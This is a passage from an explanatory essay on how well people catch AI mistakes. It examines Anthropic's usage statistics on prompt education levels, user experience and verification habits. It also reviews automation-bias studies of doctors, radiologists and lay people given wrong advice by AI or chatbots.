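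Anthropic then averaged the scores by place. The average prompt and response scores correlated at 0.925 across 117 countries and at 0.928 across 49 US states and Washington, DC. (The company left out Wyoming because much of its traffic that week was abusive.) A correlation of 1 would mean that a place's average prompt score predicted its average response score perfectly.

### From countries to people

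Even if the scores did measure users' schooling, a correlation between countries could not show that better-educated people within each country get different answers. Suppose researchers knew the real schooling of four users in each of three countries. In this invented example, the first number is the user's years of schooling and the second is the level of Claude's response.

| Country | First user | Second user | Third user | Fourth user | Average |
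|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 → 7 | 7 → 15 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 15 | 11 → 11 |
| B | 8 → 8 | 8 → 16 | 16 → 8 | 16 → 16 | 12 → 12 |
| C | 9 → 9 | 9 → 17 | 17 → 9 | 17 → 17 | 13 → 13 |

The country averages correlate perfectly. But within each country, people with little schooling get high-level responses exactly as often as people with a lot, and across all 12 users the correlation is only 0.04. The averages might correlate because country C is richer than country A, and so has both longer schooling and more office work to ask about. The ecological fallacy is to assume that what holds between places also holds between people. Huffman's study of corn growers has the same limitation because it used county averages.

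Anthropic's data show that comparing places can mislead about whether education makes people better or worse at using Claude. Across countries, Claude succeeds less often where prompts require more education. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries attempt harder tasks. Across US states, Claude succeeds more often where prompts require more education, though this link is no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controls for income, the type of use and other features of the conversations.

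Prompts and responses probably also match within single conversations. The company's June 2026 Economic Index report gives a correlation of 0.87 "across conversations", but the sentence reporting it compares types of output, so this too may be a correlation between averages. It is harder to infer a person's schooling from the level of their prompt.

### Why a prompt and its answer look alike

A prompt and its response are about the same subject, so the education levels they require would match even if schooling made no difference. In the June data, prompts that led to an academic paper needed more than 16 years of education on average, while those that led to recipes or personal guidance needed fewer than ten.

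People also paste other people's writing into their prompts. Claude's responses scored about a year higher than the prompts overall, but the difference nearly disappeared for blog posts, academic papers and emails. Anthropic suggests that these prompts often contain a draft or source material in the same style as the finished text. If a high school student pastes in a journal article and asks for a summary, the prompt's score mostly reflects the education of the article's readers.

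The same model also rates both sides. Random rating errors largely cancel out when Anthropic averages hundreds of conversations, but errors that affect both ratings in the same way don't. For example, if Claude rated all Japanese text a year too high, both of Japan's averages would rise and strengthen the correlation.

A more advanced answer also isn't necessarily better. Understanding the chatbot's answer about the illustrator's guest room would take about as much education whether the sentence about guests was true or false. An answer well above the level of the question could be harder for someone with less schooling to check. In the June data, this gap was widest, at 1.7 to 2.6 years, when people asked Claude to build apps, games or graphics.

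Schooling may still affect how people write prompts. The Argentine trial, which did record schooling, found that more educated participants gave the assistant somewhat better instructions. But the correlation in Anthropic's data would look much the same with or without such an effect.

### Faster on complex tasks, slightly less successful

The January report also compares simpler and more complex tasks. Claude estimated that its help made people nine times as fast on tasks whose prompts needed 12 years of education, and 12 times as fast on those that needed 16. Claude succeeded slightly less often on college-level tasks (66%) than on those below high school level (70%). After adjusting for the lower success rate, Anthropic still finds that Claude saves more time on complex tasks.

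These figures compare tasks, so they don't show how a graduate and a non-graduate would fare with the same one. Users also choose tasks they are more confident will work, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the report. If educated people are better at guessing what Claude can do, that advantage would be hidden in the success rates.

The time estimates also include little time for oversight. The average task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and 15 minutes with Claude, a speedup of about 12 times. Claude has access only to the chat, so the estimates leave out any checking the user does elsewhere. Half an hour spent checking the result against other sources would reduce the speedup to about four times.

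Claude also judges success, based on the text of the conversation. Most of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same model did the judging. A model that gets a tax rule wrong when answering a question may well get it wrong again when grading the answer.

A group that misses more errors could even have a higher success rate. If the illustrator misses the error, thanks the chatbot and leaves, her conversation looks like a success. If she reads the tax agency's page and comes back to object, the conversation includes a complaint and a correction, and Claude might rate it lower.

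One comparison in the January report is weak evidence that users' corrections matter. Claude succeeds less often on longer tasks, but its success rate falls much more slowly on Claude.ai than in requests sent by companies' software. On Claude.ai, the trend line reaches 50% success at tasks that would take a person about 19 hours, which is an extrapolation, compared with 3.5 hours for the software requests. Anthropic's data treat each software request as a single exchange, whereas a person on Claude.ai can notice a mistake and steer Claude back. That would be a form of oversight. But the two groups also bring different tasks, which could also explain the gap, and the comparison doesn't show which users do the steering.

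Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in these results, though it has published some unflattering ones. Once it allowed for failures, it cut its estimate of Claude's effect on US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2. The company also releases much of the underlying data, but it decides what to measure, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether Claude graded them correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that, in their published analyses, AI labs often answer their own questions. In spring 2026 it let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies on Claude data.

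### Does practice make users better?

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) used a million conversations from February to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-term users had a 10% higher success rate, and their prompts took 6% more education to understand. They also used Claude more for work and were more likely to refine a piece of work with it over several messages.

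The raw gap in success was about five percentage points. When the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap fell to about three points. It was about four when they also accounted for the version of Claude, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country. So differences in the kind of work explain only part of the longer-standing users' lead.

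Long-time users may have learned by doing, since six months with Claude gives someone many chances to find out which details to include and when to start again. But the people who signed up early were probably already different from later users. Many were programmers, for example, and a programmer might ask a better question about company finances on their first day with Claude than most people would.

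Early users who did badly may also have left. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so the average is 70%, and nobody improves. After six months, 45 of the stronger users and 20 of the weaker ones remain, and their average is 74%. The departures alone produce a four-point gap, the same size as the one in Anthropic's fullest comparison.

The education level of users' prompts rises by almost a year for each additional year since they signed up. Early users probably bring more technical work, which would make this a selection effect, since a year of using Claude doesn't add a year of schooling. The average for all users fell from 12.2 years in November to 11.9 in February, while casual questions about sports, products and home repairs became more common and coursework declined.

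Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate them better as it collects more data. Learning by doing is plausible, but the study compares different people at one moment instead of following the same people over time. To measure learning, researchers could give new users a fixed set of tasks and test them again six months later, including those who had stopped using Claude.

Even if practice does help, it may not help people catch errors, because chatbot users, unlike farmers, often never find out about their mistakes.

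### Expertise in single sessions

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), avoids the problem of place averages by measuring expertise in each session. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software on the user's instructions. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never written a program can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and spots the case it gets wrong.

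Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Experts did only a little better than intermediate users. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user seemed to work in software.

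Some of the gap comes from the way Anthropic measures it. Claude rates expertise partly by what users ask it to verify and by whether they correct Claude more often than it corrects them, so catching errors raises a user's rating. A session in which Claude repeatedly corrects the user will tend to get a low expertise rating and is also likely to end badly. Experts may also be more likely to ask for tests, which then provide the evidence of success. The measure of trouble has the opposite flaw, because it counts a user pushing back on Claude's output as a sign that things went wrong.

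The comparison by occupation is less circular. Claude infers occupations from clues such as the user's files and vocabulary, and is told not to assume that someone who codes is a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. So working in software made only a modest difference, even on software tasks. This fits Anthropic's view that knowing the problem matters more than knowing how to code. But it doesn't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of schooling, since many of the users outside software were probably lawyers, managers and scientists with degrees.

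### How often users question Claude

In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs that users checked Claude's output in 9,830 back-and-forth conversations from one week in January 2026. The index uses a list of 24 good habits that the professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. Thirteen of them take place outside the chat, so Claude marked only the other 11 as present or absent in each conversation.

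About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the goal clear | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
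| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked important facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

People who wanted a finished product gave clearer directions but questioned the result less, possibly because polished work, like fluent wording, can make checking feel unnecessary. But Anthropic points out that factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's layout. Users can also test an app by opening it or show a document to a colleague, and neither would appear in the chat.

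For the same reason, the 8.7% figure doesn't mean users fail to check 91% of the time. The illustrator could read the tax agency's page in another window and never mention it. Other conversations may contain nothing worth checking, like a request for a poem. Some users who questioned Claude's reasoning may only have asked it to explain itself, which isn't verification. And since nobody counted Claude's errors, the index can't show whether the answers people questioned were correct.

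The index also found that users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they refined their work over several exchanges, but in only 3.2% of the others. Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. However, longer conversations also give users more chances to question Claude. If users had a 2% chance of doing so in each message, they would do so at least once in 4% of conversations with two messages and 18% of those with ten. The difference could therefore arise even if users who refine their work are no more critical than others.

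The index doesn't divide users by schooling, expertise or experience with AI, so it is most useful as a baseline. A later study could record the same habits among people whose schooling and subject knowledge are known, and plant a few errors for them to find.

### What regular users find hard

In September 2026, Anthropic published *How people check Claude's work*, a study of 129 people who had registered for its AI courses at Claude Academy. A Claude-based interviewer asked them to describe recent work and how they had checked it. Sixty-two of them named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected time pressure to be the most common answer.

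Some people without a technical background had let Claude lead them through building software and couldn't tell good code from bad. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. Most survey respondents used AI every day and had for at least six months, so their difficulty rarely came from being new to chatbots. This supports the distinction between AI literacy and domain expertise, since people can know that an answer needs checking and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

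Their self-rated confidence fits this. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.9 for knowing when to verify, 3.7 for judging whether an answer was correct and 3.5 for judging whether it was complete. To notice that something is missing, a person has to know what should be there, which may not be clear from the answer.

Fifty-one percent of participants described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, tests, their own data or another person. Ten accounts mentioned a second AI, which Anthropic also counts as an outside check. A second AI is a weaker check than an official document because two models can make the same mistake.

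The participants had chosen to take a course in using AI, and only 94 of them finished the interview. They probably check AI outputs more than most users, and they may have described their habits too favorably to an interviewer from the company that ran the course. Anthropic makes no claim about how common these habits are among users generally. It also doesn't report how many of the 62 people named expertise or how much schooling they had, so the survey can't show whether education would have helped with unfamiliar subjects.

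The interviews contain 18 substantial accounts of errors that people had missed at first. Half of the people who gave these accounts said the experience had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source before it gives a recommendation, and others approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the end. But people could not report errors that they lacked the knowledge to spot and never learned of later.

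## Doctors and radiologists given wrong AI advice

People can't report errors they never noticed, so several groups of researchers have counted how many known AI errors got past doctors and other medical staff. These staff all have long schooling, so differences between them mostly reflect experience and training in the subject. When the AI was wrong, the more experienced usually did better, but even specialists with many years of practice accepted a lot of bad advice.

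### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on next steps, such as a biopsy. There was no AI, and the researchers controlled the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the system would seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

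| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, were only 3 percentage points more accurate than the least experienced when the AI's suggestions were right. The gap grew to 26 points when the suggestions were wrong, but the most experienced still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

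The table doesn't show what would happen in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, notes that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Based on the table's figures, the least experienced radiologists would be right 62% of the time and the most experienced 71% if the AI were wrong 30% of the time. If it were wrong only 2% of the time, they would be right 79% and 82% of the time. Frequent odd suggestions could also have made the radiologists suspicious, whereas rare ones might catch them off guard.

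Wrong advice from people can do similar harm. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally among doctors who thought it came from an AI and those who thought it came from a human expert.

When an AI misses a cancer, it gives the radiologist no suggestion to question. In a 2026 study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without a real AI tool while the researchers tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the tool and 39% with it. With the tool, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. But the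 readers had a median of 14 years' experience, which suggests that experience doesn't prevent omission errors either.

### Bias after 20 hours of AI training

Knowing how language models fail might help doctors resist bad advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

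The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional resources, or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

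Three other physicians, who didn't know which participants had received the errors, graded the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Participants given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20).

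A single flawed recommendation probably lowered scores by more than this average suggests, because half of the recommendations in that group had no errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. The average also includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

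Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have lost more than 14 points. It does show that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training, even among doctors who are free to ignore the AI.

### A citation that seems to fit

In an August 2026 study, Chanda and colleagues used a language model's own mistakes instead of planting errors. They gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer with the textbook or guideline passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

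The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched to the right answer in 64% of the cases where they were first wrong and the AI was right (RAIR), and kept their right answer in 65% of the cases where the AI was wrong (RSR). Both rates depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported the AI.

| Did a citation seem to support the AI? | Adopted the AI's right answer (RAIR) | Kept their own right answer (RSR) |
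|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But a sign of reliability can also make people check less. In the model of the two tax preparers, the benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so a sign that cuts this chance from 34% to 7% cuts the benefit by about four-fifths. People are then least likely to look for the errors that remain.

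A citation can also make people feel that they have already checked. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage may concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer is correct. If the chatbot had given the illustrator a link to the tax agency's page on home offices, she might have seen the $5 per square foot there and assumed that the page also confirmed the sentence about guests. The physicians were in a harder position because the rules barred them from consulting textbooks, colleagues or other outside sources. They could check the AI's answer only against their own knowledge and the passages it had selected.

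The evidence that citations caused the physicians to accept the AI's wrong answers is weaker than the table suggests. The RSR figures are based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

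In the same study, the AI was right in about 87% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all of its advice. They caught some errors, but they also rejected a lot of good advice, especially when no citation convinced them. In the 44 decisions where the physician and the AI were both wrong at first, no physician ended up with the right answer.

Signs of reliability can help if they show whether a particular answer is likely to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training again diagnosed six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, much as in the earlier trial. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined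 ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which of the two signs helped. The traffic light also did some of the checking for the physicians, and would presumably mislead them if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### What would they have done without the AI?

The radiologists in the mammogram study always had an AI suggestion, so the fall from 80% to 20% is the difference between their results with right advice and with wrong advice. It doesn't measure how much worse they did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

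*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) allows both comparisons. In the study, 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors judged whether each of 21 photographs of children's eardrums showed an acute infection, fluid without acute infection, or a normal ear. They then saw the same photographs again in a different order, with probabilities from a made-up AI that was wrong on three photographs. The table gives their accuracy on those three.

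| Participants | Without AI | With wrong AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | −18 points |
| Doctors, up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% | −16 points |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | −15 points |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | −20 points |

These three photographs were harder than the other 18. Without AI, participants were right on 41% of them, compared with 67% of the others. If Hedman and colleagues had compared only right and wrong advice, as in the mammogram study, they would have found a fall of 58 points, from 83% to 25%. But the wrong advice itself lowered accuracy by only about 16 points, from 41% to 25%.

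The same problem affects comparisons between experienced and inexperienced people. The most experienced doctors were 4 points ahead of the students with right advice and 19 points ahead with wrong advice. They did better than the students with wrong advice mainly because they were better at reading those three photographs, rather than because experience protected them from the AI. Without any AI, they had been 21 points ahead on the same photographs.

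Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the AI misled less experienced people more often. The students did lose a larger share of what they got right alone, about half compared with a third for the most experienced doctors. The figures are imprecise because they cover three photographs and the most experienced group had only 34 doctors.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was a real system, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% among the students and from 68.6% to 64.3% among the qualified radiographers.

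The qualified radiographers were also less likely than the students to say that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (19% against 33%). They don't seem to have just been stubborn, since correct advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and the students' by 13. Ideally, an overseer would respond this way. However, the differences in the groups' accuracy could be due to chance. Each person saw only three examinations, and many viewed them on a phone.

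The AI may have done so little damage partly because it performed poorly. Participants' trust in it fell during the study, from about 4 out of 5 to just over 3. The radiologists in the mammogram study, by contrast, first saw ten correct suggestions.

### From 7% to more than half

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports a much lower figure, an automation bias rate of about 7%. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI. The researchers counted automation bias only when wrong advice led an expert to change a correct estimate. An earlier review found rates of 6–11% in other medical specialties.

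Such a rate depends on what the researchers divide by. The table shows the rate calculated with two different denominators for two studies that report enough detail.

| Study | Right answers that wrong advice overturned | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions where the person was first right and the AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedman and colleagues | 174 | 3% | 54% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 | 2% | 35% |

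A hospital that wants to know how often an AI will turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one needs the smaller percentage, which depends on how often that AI is wrong. The larger one is a better guide to how well people resist wrong advice. Other studies report the increase in errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. In the ear study, errors on the three photographs with wrong advice rose by 29%, so the same data can yield 3%, 29% or 54%, depending on the measure.

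The AI did not cause every change of answer. In the ear study, when the AI agreed with a participant's right answer, participants still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time, so some of the 54% would have changed their answers anyway. The pathologists had two weeks between estimates to forget their first answers, so their second estimates would probably have differed somewhat even without the AI.

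The pathologists' task also differed from the others in that they could move part of the way towards the AI's answer. For example, a pathologist who first estimated that 40% of the cells were tumor cells might settle on 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the pathologist's own first estimate did. Giving the two similar weight is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different mistakes, but it also lets a bad suggestion make a diagnosis worse even when the pathologist doesn't fully accept it. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists abandon right estimates more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their errors were larger.

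Pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. This doesn't show that they were better at judging its advice.

### What experience buys

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) shows the clearest benefit of experience. In the study, 20 radiology residents received 15 written breast-imaging cases. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was far off. Residents saw one version of each case, chosen at random, so harder cases can't explain the results.

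Wrong AI estimates reduced how often early-stage residents recommended the right next step, from 77.3% of cases to 45.3%. The rate for advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast radiology, barely changed (from 90.7% to 89.3%). The advanced residents also noticed that something was wrong, and their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 to 1. The early-stage residents' median confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

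Fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted bad advice almost perfectly while radiologists with 15 years' experience did not, probably because their tasks differed. The residents read descriptions of what the images showed, so a resident who knew which features suggest cancer could see that a low risk estimate contradicted the text. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to decide what is there, and a suggestion from the AI can make her doubt what she sees. Knowledge of the subject seems to help most when the case contains clear evidence against the AI.

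A smaller study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. When an AI was wrong about whether a child had autism, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right two-thirds of the time, while trainees were never right. But this comparison covers only about ten decisions. The fully trained clinicians also did slightly better with wrong advice than with right advice, which suggests that chance played a large part. Both groups were confident regardless of whether the AI was right.

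Experience can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the esophagus that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong answer. Experts also have less to gain from AI help. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI help raised the accuracy of junior residents by 3.1 points and that of senior residents by 4.3. Consultants gained only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

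*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that the least experienced have the most to gain when the AI is right and often the most to lose when it is wrong. In the four larger studies that compared experience levels, the most experienced group was 15 to 44 points ahead when the AI was wrong. But in the two that also tested people without AI, most or all of that lead was already there without it. Experience therefore seems to help mainly by letting people reach the right answer themselves, which gives them a reason to object when the AI is wrong. There is less evidence that it makes them better at standing by that answer once the AI disagrees.

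The early-stage residents, the inexperienced radiologists and the Swedish medical students all had years of higher education, but wrong advice misled many of them. Long schooling is not enough to make someone a reliable overseer, though studies of medical staff can't show whether it helps.

Experienced doctors may also lose some of their advantage by working with AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced a tool that flags possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool was introduced, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. The study had no comparison group, so the patients or the season could explain some of this decline. If the decline is real, doctors who use AI every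 day could slowly lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

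## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

Unlike doctors who consult an AI, most people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms don't know which facts matter to a diagnosis, and they may leave out the most important one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios to assess. Three chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. Participants using the same chatbots named one only about a third of the time, less often than those who looked for information in their usual way.

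### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best next step for each. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists.

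The experiment ran from August to October 2024, with a sample meant to represent the UK's adult population. Participants assessed up to two scenarios each. They chose one of five next steps, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as right if they included at least one from the doctors' list. Three groups used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

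| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best next step | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the best next step | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

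The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval, 1.45 to 2.13), which works out to naming one in at most about 48% of answers. They were also more likely to name a condition that the doctors had marked as a serious "red flag".

The groups did about equally well at choosing the next step. Across all four, 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. Even alone, the models were right only 56% of the time, so they had less of an advantage to offer users here. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found a similar overlap. Language models chose the right level of care in 58–76% of cases, and unaided laypeople in 47–62%.

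In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That is true of naming conditions, but the experiment found no difference in the choice of next step, which matters more to a patient, so the conclusion is too broad. The experiment also didn't test people's own judgement separately, because most of the control group searched online.

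The people who used GPT-4o don't seem to have noticed that it hadn't helped. They were about as confident as the control group in their choice of next step, and more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Describing the problem and choosing an answer

The first three rows of the table show that relevant conditions were lost at two stages. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of the models' answers when they had the full scenario, in 69% of conversations with users, and in at most 34.5% of users' final answers. The share fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-scenario answers and the conversations, and by at least 34 between the conversations and the users' final answers.

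The second loss matters more. When a relevant condition came up in a conversation, users included one in their answer at most half the time. If they had described the scenarios perfectly, a relevant condition would have come up 95% of the time. But if they had still carried only half of these through to their answers, they would have scored about 48%, roughly the same as the control group. If they had described the scenarios no better than they did but always included the relevant condition in their answers, they would have scored 69%.

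Neither loss is entirely the users' fault. The first includes cases where the model misread a good description or the user never asked what the condition might be. The second may include users who took a suggestion seriously and chose the right next step but didn't write the condition down.

Bean and colleagues also measured how well users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, and 38.7% of those were on it. Per 100 conversations, about 75 of the models' 221 suggestions would be right, as would about 51 of the 133 conditions users listed. Choosing 133 of the suggestions at random would give about 45 right answers, so users' judgement added only about six. Even this gain is uncertain, because the count behind the study's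 main results comes to roughly 44 relevant conditions per 100 answers, which is no better than chance.

A suggestion that wasn't on the list could still be reasonable, since a good doctor also mentions conditions in order to rule them out, and a different panel might have listed a few more. But the low figure shows that users had a lot to sort through.

The scoring didn't penalise users for listing wrong conditions, so a user who copied everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored 66–73%, about twice what users actually scored. By this measure, the lay users relied on AI too little, whereas the doctors who accepted wrong advice relied on it too much. But copying everything wouldn't have been good oversight, since two-thirds of the list would have been wrong. The users seem to have dropped good and bad suggestions at nearly the same rate.

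Interviews suggest why the second loss is hard to avoid. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people let symptom checkers and language models gather and analyse information, but combine it and make the final decision themselves. People without medical knowledge are least equipped for that last step.

### A headache that came on suddenly

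To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have led to the right answer.

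In the most worrying example, two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The full transcripts show that only the second user said the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. Bean and colleagues nevertheless present the case as an example of inconsistency, because the messages were so similar.

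The first user left out a crucial fact, but the model handled the message badly too. Those three symptoms can also indicate meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. A doctor who heard about them would have asked how the headache began.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with what users left out. In two conversations, the model gave a right answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and then recommended calling Australia's emergency number. Users can easily catch that last error without medical training, and those who noticed it would have had good reason to check the rest.

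Some participants did manage to oversee the chatbot. Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms in one participant's kidney stone scenario, but the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Another participant seems to have deliberately withheld some information, then used it to test the conditions the model suggested. This is a clever check, because a correct diagnosis should also fit a symptom the model wasn't given. But it could backfire if the user withholds the symptom that matters most for the diagnosis.

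Other participants made checking harder for themselves. Several mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Thirty conversations are too few to show how common these habits are, or whether the participants who tested the model had more schooling than those who trusted its tone.

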